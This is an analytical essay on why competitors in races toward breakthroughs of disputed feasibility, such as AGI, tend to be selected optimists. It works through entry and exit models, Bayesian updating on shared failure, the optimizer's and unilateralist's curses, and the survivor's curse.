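# Selection of optimists in races toward breakthroughs of disputed feasibility

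## What the claim says and what would have to be true

A race of disputed feasibility is a contest to be first to a breakthrough when informed people disagree about whether it is possible, or possible soon. Competitors spend money long before anyone knows whether they can succeed. People who think the breakthrough is likely have the most reason to enter and the least reason to quit, so those still competing at any later date may be more convinced that it is near than equally informed people who stayed out or left. If so, part of their confidence reflects this selection, and outsiders who treat that confidence as expert evidence should discount it.

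One example is the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, so a forecast is hard to interpret without knowing which one its author used. In December 2025 Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, gave current technology at most a 1% chance of reaching AGI, according to *IBM CEO warns there’s ‘no way’ hyperscalers like Google and Amazon will* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He expected AGI to need more than large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. IBM built the first AI to defeat a human chess champion, but TIME (2025) noted that it does not train big models now, so a survey of only the companies that do would miss Krishna's estimate. Quiroz-Gutierrez put 2025 AI infrastructure spending by the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, at about $380 billion. Meta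 paid some $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang in charge of a new superintelligence division to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026).

### Five links

The general claim needs more than one chief executive who stayed out. It is a chain of five links:

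1. Beliefs about feasibility differ, and go on differing after people have heard each other out.
2. Entry sorts people by belief, because those who think the breakthrough likely are readier to start.
3. Exit sorts them again, because setbacks drive out the doubtful first.
4. Those who remain do not correct their beliefs for this selection.
5. Their conviction changes how they treat risk, including risk to other people.

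Selection can sort people by belief only if they keep disagreeing about whether the breakthrough is feasible. Entry and exit can partly substitute for each other, since either would leave a group of believers. A difference of opinion becomes a mistake when racers fail to correct their beliefs. Conviction could change how racers treat risk even if they had made no mistake.

**Lasting disagreement.** A racer's feasibility belief, p, is the probability it gives to the breakthrough being achievable by the research under way. Krishna's 1%, for example, is about current technology, so it is compatible with a high expectation of AGI by some other route. An optimist is a racer whose p is high relative to others', which does not imply that the racer is wrong.

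Two people's p can differ because one of them has private information, meaning evidence the other lacks, such as an unpublished result. It can also differ because they started with different beliefs, or priors, even if neither has extra evidence. Private information alone can't easily sustain an open disagreement. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* sets out Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if people start from the same prior, private information cannot leave them with different beliefs once those beliefs are common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on). This is because a colleague's stubborn optimism is evidence, and a listener who shares her prior has to take it into account.

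Scholars have long disagreed about whether priors may reasonably differ. Cowen and Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?* argues that honest truth-seekers with common priors should not knowingly disagree, and it challenges the use of differing priors to justify disagreement. Morris's *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995) asks why economists accept personal tastes but resist personal probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each decision maker. The answer matters to an outsider trying to judge whether a breakthrough is feasible. If the racers hold private information, their decision to enter is a reason to think the breakthrough more feasible. If they merely started from different priors, their entry is mostly evidence about those priors and only weak evidence about the breakthrough. Krishna's rivals kept building after he gave his odds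 on a podcast, which looks more like differing priors, though it would look the same if they hadn't heard him.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes the argument for AI. A person's forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive depends partly on what she knows about AI and partly on other things, such as a generally hopeful temperament. Hopeful people are more likely to go into AI, and those hopeful about human-level AI are more likely to go into AGI research. The field's forecasts should therefore be earlier than those of randomly chosen people with the same knowledge. In an old collection of public predictions, the median AGI researcher was about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher outside AGI. Selection also leaves those who stay out somewhat too pessimistic, but AI Impacts reasons that they far outnumber those who go in, so most of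 the distortion should be in the smaller group's forecasts. AI Impacts concedes that expertise could produce the same gap, because the people closest to the work may simply know more. This is the hardest objection to answer.

**Exit.** A racer should quit when p falls below its exit threshold, the belief at which the expected gain from another moment of research no longer covers the cost. An optimist starts further above that line. Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)*, work out a related case. Each entrepreneur in their model searches along a randomly wandering path, pays a cost c per unit of time, and may stop whenever she likes and keep the best thing she has found. The path in truth has no upward drift. She believes that hers drifts upward at rate μ. Her best policy is to quit once her current position has fallen some distance d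 below her best so far, and if she does not care about her rank among other entrepreneurs, that distance is

d = σ² ln(c / (c − μ)) / (2μ),

where σ is the volatility of the path. Set σ and c to 1. An entrepreneur with no illusions tolerates a fall of 0.5, and one who imagines a drift of 0.5 tolerates about 0.69. The second searches nearly twice as long on average and ends with a discovery about 39% better, but once she has paid for the extra search she is some 15% worse off than her sober counterpart.

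So false optimism delays quitting, and it can raise output while hurting the person who holds it. However, the model differs from a race of disputed feasibility because everyone in it is equally deluded, each about her own project. Howes and colleagues compare whole populations with more or less optimism. A model of sorting would have to put sober and deluded searchers in the same race and track who is still in it late on.

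**Failure to correct.** Suppose seven firms estimate a project's chance of success. The evidence warrants 20%, and their estimates run from 5% to 35% in steps of five. The project looks profitable only to firms that put the chance above 22%, so three enter, with an average estimate of 30%. All three estimates are too high, even though the seven average 20%. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that this can happen without irrationality. An agent who has his own prior and picks the action he thinks most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated that action's chances than to have underestimated them.

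An entrant who regarded all seven estimates as equally good would replace its own with the average, 20%, and stay out. Correction therefore tends to remove entrants from the group under study. An entrant with a different prior sees nothing to correct, because it thinks the other six have misjudged.

There is some evidence that people miss the problem even in simple settings. In the four studies of *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, students and managers behaved as if unaware that overestimating an option makes them more likely to choose it, and they expected too much of what they chose. In *Investment strategy and selection bias*, Jehiel (2018) explains why experience may not correct this. His investors judge a new project by looking up past projects that gave them the same signal. But they can see only projects that somebody carried out, and a project usually went ahead because its backer had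 received an encouraging signal of his own. The projects they see are therefore better than the average proposal, and investors who rely on them invest too much.

Conviction that a breakthrough is near could make a laboratory either more or less careful about risk. A laboratory that thinks a rival is months from the goal has a reason to skimp on testing, but if it thinks it is about to build something very powerful itself, it has a reason to test more. Beliefs about danger also vary separately from beliefs about feasibility. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and now the head of his own company, called Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei deluded. In November 2026, according to Expansión, Amodei defended Anthropic's commitment to keep training and release to a pace that safety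 and human control allow, and Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse project by months. Both were describing their own companies' caution, and what the companies do when a delay would lose them the lead is a better test.

### Four reasons to enter

Even when a race is full of believers, they may have entered for reasons other than belief. Suppose a physicist gives up $2 million in pay and savings to leave her university and found a fusion company. She will compete against nine equally good teams, and the first to succeed will earn $200 million. Her colleagues give the technology a 5% chance of working. On those figures, her expected gain is 0.05 × 0.1 × $200 million, or $1 million, which is less than she gives up, so she should stay at the university.

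She may resign because she puts feasibility at 20%, which raises her expected gain to $4 million. She may accept the 5% but believe that her team has a 40% chance of being first, compared with 10% for an average team, which also gives $4 million. She may accept both of her colleagues' figures but have a high risk tolerance, meaning she is willing to gamble at given odds, even when the gamble loses money on average. Or she may hold a patent that would make success worth $800 million to her, which again gives $4 million. A university that kept her post open would have a similar effect by reducing what she stands to lose. Her colleagues cannot tell from her resignation which of these reasons she had.

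Each reason should lead to different behavior in other situations. A founder who thinks the breakthrough is likely to be feasible should be happy to own shares in the rival teams, but one who only thinks her own team is better should not. A founder who enjoys long shots should also take them elsewhere in her life. The patent holder should lose interest if a court strikes down the patent.

Confidence in one's own team becomes overconfidence when it exceeds what the evidence warrants. Psychologists distinguish three forms: overestimation is rating one's own performance too highly, overplacement is ranking oneself too highly relative to others, and overprecision is being too sure that one's estimates are accurate. The physicist who claims a 40% chance for an average team is overplacing. Overprecision would matter more later, because a founder who is too sure of her estimate learns too little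 from a failed experiment and quits too late.

Founders do not necessarily have all three forms of overconfidence. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) found that on difficult tasks people overestimate how well they did but wrongly believe they did worse than others, with the reverse on easy tasks. Scientific breakthroughs are among the most difficult tasks. It is also unclear whether overconfidence is a fixed trait that entry could select for. In a poster comparing baseball forecasts, reasoning puzzles and guesses of people's weights, Li (2024) reported that overestimation and overplacement were not stable across tasks, though overprecision might be, depending on how it is measured.

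Howes and colleagues roughly compare self-belief with risk tolerance, using country-level data. The share of people who say they can start a business accounts for about 31% of the variation in entrepreneurship across 50 countries, while stated willingness to take risks accounts for under 1% across 33. This is only weak evidence that self-belief matters more, because running a business teaches people that they can run one, and national averages may hide a good deal about the individuals who found firms. The comparison also concerns belief in oneself rather than belief that a technology will work.

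IBM's absence from the AGI race also has several possible explanations. Krishna doubts the payoff as well as the feasibility. IBTimes UK's *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna Says AI Is Not A Bubble* covers an interview in which he estimated that the planned data centres would need an extra $1 trillion to $2 trillion of revenue a year to pay for themselves. He did not believe that revenue was there, and he expected no more than two or three companies to succeed with leading models. He might therefore have stayed out even if he had given AGI a 30% chance. General caution is a weaker explanation. Williams, in *IBM’s Krishna*, describes continued heavy investment in quantum computing, a risky technology, and Masters of Scale's *IBM’s $10 billion bet on what comes after AI* includes the danger of avoiding risk among its themes. Krishna may also have arrived at his 1% estimate after IBM decided to stay out.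 An executive has some reason to be pessimistic about where big models lead if their company does not train them, and optimistic if it has spent $100 billion on data centres.

### Selected is not the same as wrong

Selection makes the racers more optimistic, on average, than the pool they came from. Whether this makes them less accurate depends on how optimistic the pool was to begin with. If informed opinion as a whole was too pessimistic, selection keeps the people who are closest to being right.

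Events during the race can also change the answer. In late November 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the machine-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A mathematical proof is not AGI as defined above, but Claude is a large language model, and if the report holds up, anyone who in 2025 gave that line of research at most a 1% chance has reason to reconsider that estimate.

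The final outcome will be weak evidence of whether the racers' beliefs were reasonable. If a thousand restaurant founders each expect to succeed, we can test their confidence by counting how many fail. But the racers are all betting on the feasibility of the same breakthrough, so they will be right or wrong together. If the evidence warrants 30% confidence and they have 90%, they are badly overconfident but still have a 30% chance of being right.

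For this reason, no single kind of evidence can settle the claim. A formal model can show that sorting follows from certain assumptions, but not that a real race meets them. Laboratory experimenters set the true odds and can measure error directly, but the stakes are small and everyone knows the tasks are possible. Field data on founders and inventors involve real stakes and, eventually, known results, although the four reasons for entry are hard to separate. Surveys can compare the timelines of people nearer to and further from AGI research, but cannot show which group is right until the forecast dates have passed. Case records preserve what founders and investors said and did at the time, although founders who are raising money have a strong incentive to sound sure.

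## Models of entry and exit when racers disagree about feasibility

A racer's exit threshold depends on a few quantities. Suppose several firms pursue the same breakthrough. If it is feasible, each active firm succeeds at a constant rate λ, so its chance of success in any short period is λ times the length of the period. If it is infeasible, no firm ever succeeds. Research costs a firm c a year and may bring in side revenue of y a year, perhaps from sales of an unfinished version of the technology. The first firm to succeed receives a prize worth V, and the others receive nothing. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, analyse a race of this kind, with a patent as the prize and no side revenue, and trace its basic structure to a model Choi published in 1991.

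A firm with feasibility belief p expects research to bring in pλV + y a year. It carries on while pλV + y ≥ c, so its threshold is

p* = (c − y) / (λV).

A firm should not carry on below p* in the hope that its prospects will improve, because the only good news in this model is success. Every year without a breakthrough makes feasibility less likely, so a project that is unprofitable to continue will stay that way. Awaya and Krishna prove this by adding up the firm's expected profit over time. Each moment contributes an amount proportional to p − p*, multiplied by the chance that nobody has succeeded yet and discounted for interest. The contributions are positive until p falls to p* and negative afterwards, so the firm does best to stop when p reaches p*.

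Rivals do not change the threshold. They may take the prize first, which makes the race as a whole less profitable. But as long as nobody has won, a firm's own chance of winning in the next month is the same with ten rivals as with none. Rivals do change how fast p falls, because their failures are evidence too. (If they know something the firm does not, their decisions to quit may also be informative.)

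If the breakthrough is feasible, the chance that n firms all fail for t years is e^(−nλt). If it is infeasible, they are certain to fail. By Bayes' rule, a firm that observes this much failure multiplies its odds on feasibility by the ratio of those two chances:

p_t / (1 − p_t) = e^(−nλt) × p_0 / (1 − p_0),

where p_0 is its belief at the start and p_t its belief after t years. In logarithms, the log-odds fall by λ for every racer-year, meaning one firm at work for one year. Four firms failing for a year is as discouraging as one firm failing for four.

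Shared failure lowers a believer's and a doubter's log-odds by the same amount, so it never brings them closer together on that scale. In ordinary probabilities it can even drive them apart. With λ = 0.1, after eight racer-years of failure, a firm that started at 0.9 falls to about 0.8, and a firm that started at 0.6 falls to about 0.4. The gap between them grows from 0.3 to about 0.4, even though both have updated correctly on the same evidence.

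### Five firms and one goal

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.1, so a lone firm would need ten years on average to succeed if the goal is feasible. Research costs $1 billion a year, the prize is worth $100 billion, and there is no side revenue. The threshold p* is then 1/(0.1 × 100), or 0.1. Five firms have heard each other's arguments and still hold priors of 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. None has private information, so the others learn nothing when one quits.

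The 0.05 firm stays out. The 0.2 firm enters with odds of feasibility at 1 to 4 and will leave when they reach 1 to 9. Its log-odds must fall by 0.81, which takes 8.1 racer-years, or 2.0 years with four firms at work. Failures then accumulate more slowly because fewer firms remain. The 0.4 firm leaves after 5.3 years and the 0.6 firm after 9.4. The 0.9 firm continues alone for another eighteen years and leaves after 27.3.

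| Moment | Year | Beliefs of firms still racing | Their average | Average of all five firms | Chance of getting this far if feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 100% |
| After first exit | 2.0 | 0.23, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 44% |
| After second exit | 5.3 | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 17% |
| After third exit | 9.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 7% |
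| After last exit | 27.3 | none | – | 0.03 | 1% |

When the 0.2 firm leaves, the average belief of the active firms rises from 0.38 to 0.48, although no firm has become more hopeful and every firm's belief is lower than when it started. A journalist who surveyed the industry a week before the exit and a week after would find a marked recovery in confidence.

The gap between the racers' average belief and that of the whole group also widens over time. At the start, the racers' average is about 1.2 times the average of all five firms. By the time only the 0.9 firm remains in the race, the ratio is 3.5. Exit contributes more to the gap than entry in this example, but only because there is one sceptic. If twenty firms had held a prior of 0.05 instead of one, the average across all 24 firms at the start would have been 0.13, against 0.53 among the four that entered. When most informed people never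 consider joining, entry probably contributes more than exit.

Start-up costs make the condition for entry stricter still. A firm must expect to earn back the cost of its laboratory before it builds one, but it ignores that cost when it later decides whether to continue. With interest ignored, the 0.2 firm expects to gain about $0.9 billion from a race against the other three, and the 0.9 firm expects about $25 billion. A laboratory that cost $2 billion to set up would therefore deter the 0.2 firm but not the 0.9 firm.

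How much an outsider should worry about the survivors' confidence depends on what else can be inferred from the state of the race. If the goal is feasible, there is a 56% chance that some firm reaches it before any firm quits. The firm that began 90% confident of feasibility ends up alone only 7% of the time if the goal is feasible, and always if it is not. An outsider who began at 50% should therefore drop to about 7% on finding that firm alone, while the firm itself is still at 40%. Selection for optimists is thus strongest in the races where the optimists are most likely to be wrong.

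This inference assumes that everyone knows λ. If the breakthrough is feasible but five times harder than the firms assumed, the 0.9 firm will be left racing alone 59% of the time, and all the firms will give up 42% of the time. A long series of failures is then only moderate evidence that the goal is impossible.

Optimists are also more likely to win because they stay in the race longer. If the goal is feasible, the 0.9 firm has a 34% chance of being first and the 0.2 firm a 14% chance, although they are equally good at research. The successful pioneers described in histories will therefore be more confident, on average, than the full group of people who tried.

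In the model, believing that a breakthrough is feasible affects entry and exit differently from believing that it is near. A lone firm with a prior of 0.9 that expects a feasible breakthrough to take ten years on average gives up after 44 years. If it expects five years, its threshold drops from 0.1 to 0.05, but each year of failure counts twice as heavily against feasibility, and it gives up after 26. Expecting a faster breakthrough thus makes entry easier, since a firm with a prior of 0.07 would now enter, but it can make exit earlier. People who think the goal is certain and distant should therefore outlast those who think it is certain and close, unless the latter respond to failure by moving their expected date back instead of doubting the goal.

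### How money can keep a sceptic in

A racer's decision to enter or exit depends on more than its belief about feasibility. If each firm in the example earns side revenue of $0.5 billion a year, the threshold halves to 0.05. The firm that stayed out is now exactly on the borderline, and the firm with an initial belief of 0.2 stays for 3.9 years instead of 2.0. The more optimistic firms also exit almost two years later than before.

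If revenue covers the whole cost of research, the threshold is zero and a firm's belief no longer determines whether it exits. Suppose the 0.05 firm has such revenue and the other four have none. It enters, and if nobody succeeds, the other firms leave in the same order as before, ending with the 0.9 firm after 15.7 years. The only firm left is the one that was least optimistic at the start. It now puts the probability of feasibility below 0.1%, but it has no reason to stop because its research has no net cost.

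Side revenue has this effect only if it depends on the research. If a firm could dismiss its researchers and keep selling the same product, those sales don't count toward y. This is hard to judge when customers expect regular improvements, as buyers of AI products do, because a firm that stops its research may not lose customers until the following year.

A bigger prize has the same effect. Doubling V halves p*, and a prize of $10 trillion would lower it to 0.1%. We could then infer very little about a firm's beliefs from its presence in the race, because almost any belief would justify taking part.

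The same breakthrough may also be worth different amounts to different firms. Awaya and Krishna credit Kenneth Arrow with the argument that an established monopolist has less to gain from a new product that replaces its old one. But the monopolist also has a lot to lose if a rival gets there first, because a monopoly usually earns more than two competing firms combined. Awaya and Krishna cite a study by Igami of the hard-disk industry, where many firms failed to move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Igami attributed about 60% of the turnover to Arrow's effect. Smaller drives were clearly possible, so this kind of sorting can happen without disagreement about feasibility.

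Finally, a sceptic can stay in the race because it has no better use for its resources. If a firm could earn s a year by using its people and equipment elsewhere, staying costs it c + s, and the threshold becomes (c + s − y)/(λV). With s at $1 billion and no side revenue, p* in the example doubles to 0.2. If two firms both put feasibility at 0.15 and only one had this alternative, that firm would leave and the other would stay. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) obtain this result in a model of two players who each divide their effort between a risky project and a safe one, where the safe project pays one player more than the other. When the safe payoffs differ enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player abandons the risky project at a fixed level of belief, and the player with the better safe project experiments less. They offer this as a reason why innovations often come from startups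 rather than market leaders. Models of this type are not quite races, because one player's success does not shut out the other, but the effect of the outside option does not depend on who gets the prize.

An outsider who sees a firm in the race can therefore conclude only that the firm's belief is at least (c + s − y)/(λV). Startups with few alternatives may look more optimistic than established firms, even if all of them would give the same odds.

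### Choosing what one overrates

The five firms started with different priors, but the example doesn't specify that any of them was wrong. Van den Steen's point that people tend to pick the actions they overrate also applies to the choice of a route. Suppose three researchers are choosing between three routes to a breakthrough, each with a true 20% chance of working. Each researcher gives one route 10%, another 20% and another 30%, so her estimates are correct on average. But the researchers disagree about which route deserves which figure, and each takes the one she puts at 30%. All three are then too optimistic about the route they chose. If they chose different routes, each may also think she chose better than both of her colleagues, whose routes she rated at 10% and 20%.

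Several other apparent biases follow from the same mechanism. Van den Steen shows that such agents will tend to credit their successes to their choice of action and blame their failures on outside causes. In the example, when a route fails, the researcher who gave it 30% is more inclined to suspect bad luck than a colleague who gave it 10%. The agents will also overestimate how much control they have over the outcome. In an earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?* (2002), Van den Steen adds that these biases hinder learning.

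Slow learning can delay exit enough that a firm with a lower prior stays longer than one with a higher prior. Suppose the 0.6 firm attributes half of the failures to bad luck, and so reduces its log-odds by 0.05 per racer-year instead of 0.1. It now needs 52 racer-years of failure to reach its threshold, while the 0.9 firm, which discounts no failures, needs 44. People who remain late in a race may therefore have been unusually hopeful at the start or unusually hard to discourage since, and a survey of their current beliefs would not distinguish between the two.

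In *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, Van den Steen (2011) shows that people can overestimate the precision of their estimates because they give more weight to information they consider precise. For example, a scientist might have two measurements whose errors both have a variance of 1. She thinks the first is 50% more precise than it is and the second 50% less precise, so she is right about their average precision. She gives the first a weight of three quarters and the second a quarter, and calculates that the error of her combined estimate has a variance of 0.5. The true variance is 0.625, because she relied most on the measurement whose precision she overestimated. Van den Steen finds that this overestimation tends to increase as agents get more data, which suggests that years of research could leave racers more sure of their estimates than the research justifies.

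The optimizer's curse is similar but involves only one person. An executive estimates the value of several projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if her estimates are right on average, the highest is likely to be an overestimate, so she should expect to be disappointed. Smith and Winkler proved this result in 2006. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains it with a case in which every project is worth zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is too high by about 0.85 on average, and the highest of thirty by about 2. A scientist who devotes her career to the most promising of thirty possible breakthroughs is therefore likely to overestimate its value by more than a scientist who considered only three.

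The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about how valuable such projects usually are. If true values vary as much as the errors do, an estimate should move halfway back towards the average project. This can change which project someone chooses, as well as how much they expect from it. A reader of the essay illustrated this with ten boxes of coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box was reliably labelled 50. The other nine had unreliable labels ranging from 36 to 60, and all held 45 coins. Anyone who went by the labels would take the box marked 60 and get five fewer coins than were in the box marked 50.

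Other readers objected that the remedy requires a prior, and that it is not obvious where to get one. This is a serious problem in a race of disputed feasibility, because nobody has a record of earlier attempts at a breakthrough that would be the first of its kind, whereas a company that drills for oil can look up how earlier wells turned out. One person will compare the project with perpetual motion machines and another with powered flight. Both can correct for the optimizer's curse and still disagree as much as before.

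Van den Steen's effect would also remain after careful correction. The executive who is subject to the optimizer's curse has made a mistake by her own standards, since she would expect disappointment if she thought about how she chose. The three researchers have not made this mistake, because each has already combined her evidence with her own prior.

For similar reasons, confident behaviour is weak evidence of irrationality. Awaya and Krishna point out that a startup with encouraging information may rationally continue a project after a better-informed competitor has abandoned it, and that this would look overconfident to an outsider. They cite work by Benoît and Dubra showing that fully rational people can appear overconfident purely because of the information they have.

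If founders talk themselves into believing in their companies, their estimates of success should rise after they commit. If selection explains their optimism, the estimates should already be too high beforehand. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* draws this contrast between selection and motivated reasoning. Asking potential founders for their odds before they decide would help to tell the two apart, but interviewing them five years later would not.

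### One optimist is enough

Some projects need only one person to go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each launch an initiative without the others' consent. Each forms her own estimate of its value and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is W and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one of N people acts is

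1 − F(−W)^N.

Suppose the true value is −1, so the initiative is harmful, and the judges' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single judge goes ahead 16% of the time. With five independent judges, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a group of people with unbiased judgment and good intentions can be very likely to do something that most of them oppose.

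The selection of optimists is a form of the optimizer's curse, with people in place of projects. The highest of five estimates exceeds the truth by 1.16 standard deviations on average, whether one person rates five equally good projects or five people rate one. Even if the average estimate is quite accurate, whether a race of disputed feasibility begins depends on the most hopeful person with the means to start it. As more people acquire the means, that person is likely to be further above the average.

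This result depends partly on the judges' errors being independent. Experts read the same papers and talk to each other, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance of each judge's error is common to all of them, the chance that at least one of five acts falls from 58% to about 41%, still far above the 16% for a single judge.

Joseph Rotblat's decisions about the atomic bomb, one of the paper's historical cases, show both entry and exit. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody, though he correctly assumed that others were running similar experiments. After war broke out he thought it likely that Germany was working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues, which according to Bostrom and colleagues triggered the British project. He later left the Manhattan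 Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. The bomb was feasible, and his reasons for joining and leaving concerned the rival and the use of the weapon, so an observer would have been wrong to take his exit as a sign of doubt about the physics.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies: pooling information, deferring to existing institutions, taking a majority vote, or requiring a higher estimate of an initiative's value before acting. If the values of initiatives and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1, and the average value is zero, each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1.

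The paper's discussion of who should vote anticipates the selection of optimists. Some people lack the means to carry out the initiative only because they once judged it a bad idea, so limiting the vote to those with the means will favour going ahead. In the example of the five firms, the average belief after the second exit is 0.40 among the firms still racing and 0.19 among all five.

The formula assumes that people act naively on their own estimates, but *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that sensible people would not. Suppose three scientists must each decide whether to publish a risky paper, with even prior odds that publication would do good. Each forms an impression that is right 75% of the time, and one scientist's impression is favourable. Her decision matters only if the other two stay silent. If everyone follows their impressions, that silence means the other two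 both have unfavourable impressions. Two unfavourable impressions and one favourable one leave a 25% chance that publication would do good, so she should keep quiet despite her own impression.

But if everyone reasons like this, nobody can learn anything from the others' silence, and she might as well publish. The solution is for scientists with favourable impressions to publish only some of the time. In the essay's example with fifteen scientists, each has about a 15% chance of publishing when her impression is favourable. A harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all act naively. If they shared their impressions and took a majority vote, the figure would fall to about 2%. On whether people reason this way in practice, the essay cites a study of federal auctions in which firms handled a similar problem very well.

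The scientist's reasoning does not transfer easily to a race for a private prize. She does not mind who publishes, so she can ignore every case in which somebody else does. A firm does mind who wins, so it has a reason to enter even when others already have. A firm that wins the race has the breakthrough, so its optimism turned out to be justified, while an optimistic firm that is wrong spends years on research that leads nowhere. This differs from the winner's curse in auctions, where the firm that wins an oil field discovers that its rivals all thought the field was worth less.

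Differing priors weaken the argument too. A scientist who thinks her colleagues started with the wrong priors has less reason to defer to their silence. According to the essay, differing priors do not quite restore the original result, particularly when people's impressions are accurate. This seems right for the risky paper, where many informed people have looked at the same question. It is less convincing for a breakthrough that nobody has come close to, because impressions of its feasibility are probably not very accurate.

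The resulting excess of initiatives may or may not be harmful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues from history that people who acted alone, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, have often done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues had already considered this objection. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier generations may have been so deferential to authority that a bias towards acting alone brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. Neither side has a count of the failures, so the historical examples are weak evidence either way.

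Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that a market economy depends on innovators who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, even though most of those ideas are indeed worthless. The curse may therefore be a fair warning to an individual entrepreneur that she is likely to fail, but not an argument against entrepreneurship in general.

In the five-firm example, the four entrants together have roughly a 99% chance of reaching the goal if it is feasible, and will spend about $44 billion for nothing if it is not. Ignoring interest, an outsider who counts only the $100 billion prize as a benefit should want the race to take place if she puts feasibility above about 33%. If the breakthrough is worth ten times as much to the public as to the winner, that threshold falls to just over 4%. Even the firm that stayed out because it put feasibility at 5% should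 then consider the race worthwhile for the public.

That calculation assumes that the project harms nobody, whether it succeeds or fails. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no existing protection, and he names small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. By contrast, a researcher who sends a promising but possibly toxic molecule to the next stage of drug development can rely on years of later testing to catch the problem. Armstrong thinks future AI fits all three categories and that its innovators need to allow for the curse themselves.

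## Models in which racers learn from each other's exits

The five firms in the earlier example learned nothing from each other's exits, because they knew each other's priors and could have predicted when each would leave. If the firms had private information, one that left early would probably have seen something discouraging, and the remaining firms should lower their own estimates.

How far racers should lower their estimates of feasibility when a rival exits depends on how much of their disagreement comes from evidence. Suppose the five firms all started from a prior of 50% and reached their beliefs of 5%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 90% only because each had run an independent experiment. If they pooled their results, they would all put the chance of feasibility at 10.6%, just above the exit threshold of 10%, and all five would quit within seven weeks. When the disagreement came from differing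 priors instead, the most optimistic firm kept going for 27 years.

In an intermediate case, the 0.9 firm might count only half of each rival's departure from 50% (in log-odds) as evidence and attribute the rest to temperament. Its belief then falls to about 51%, and it will tolerate 22 racer-years of failure instead of 44.

Rivals rarely pool their results. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) cites a 1994 survey of 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories, which found that firms typically protect their inventions through secrecy and lead time. A rival's decision to stay in the race or quit may therefore be the only evidence a firm gets about what the rival knows.

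### The survivor's curse

Moscarini and Squintani model a race between two firms for a single prize. Before starting, each firm receives a private signal about how promising the project is. From then on it sees only whether anyone has won and whether its rival is still active. A firm that quits cannot come back.

The following numbers illustrate this, using the same family of distributions as the paper's main example. Nobody knows the rate at which research succeeds. Before seeing any evidence, both firms expect a rate of 0.1 a year, with low rates more likely than high ones. The prize is worth ten years of research costs, so a firm should continue as long as it expects a rate above 0.1. Each firm has privately run a pilot study, which succeeds at the same rate as the main research. Firm A's pilot took five years to succeed and firm B's took six.

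If A considered only its own pilot and the two firms' failures, it would quit after 2.5 years. But B is still in the race, so B's pilot cannot have gone very badly, and A stays longer. B reasons the same way about A. In equilibrium, B plans to leave after 5.7 years and A after 6.4.

When B leaves, A can infer from the exit date that B's pilot took exactly six years. Until then A knew only that it had taken six years or less. A's expected success rate drops from about 0.104 to 0.093, which is below the threshold, so A leaves immediately. If the firms had compared pilots at the start, both would have left after 4.5 years. Each stayed 1.2 years too long, partly because the other was still in the race. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse, in which a firm quits as soon as it sees its rival quit and regrets not having left earlier.

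A racer can also regret quitting too early, which Moscarini and Squintani call the quitter's curse. If A's pilot had succeeded immediately, A would have continued alone for 2.6 years after B left. B would then have realised that A's evidence was better than B had assumed, and that B should have stayed until year seven.

A similar inference applies to entry. With a five-year pilot, A is willing to start only if B starts too. If B did not start, A would conclude that B's pilot had gone badly and would drop out. Moscarini and Squintani think this form of imitation is very common in real research races.

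Moscarini and Squintani also suggest a test that outsiders could use. If the firms' signals were public, firms with different costs would almost always quit at different times. When such firms quit almost together, each may have stayed in because the others did. Private information can also explain why similar firms quit at very different times, they add. Differing priors would produce that pattern too, so only near-simultaneous exits help to distinguish private information from differing priors.

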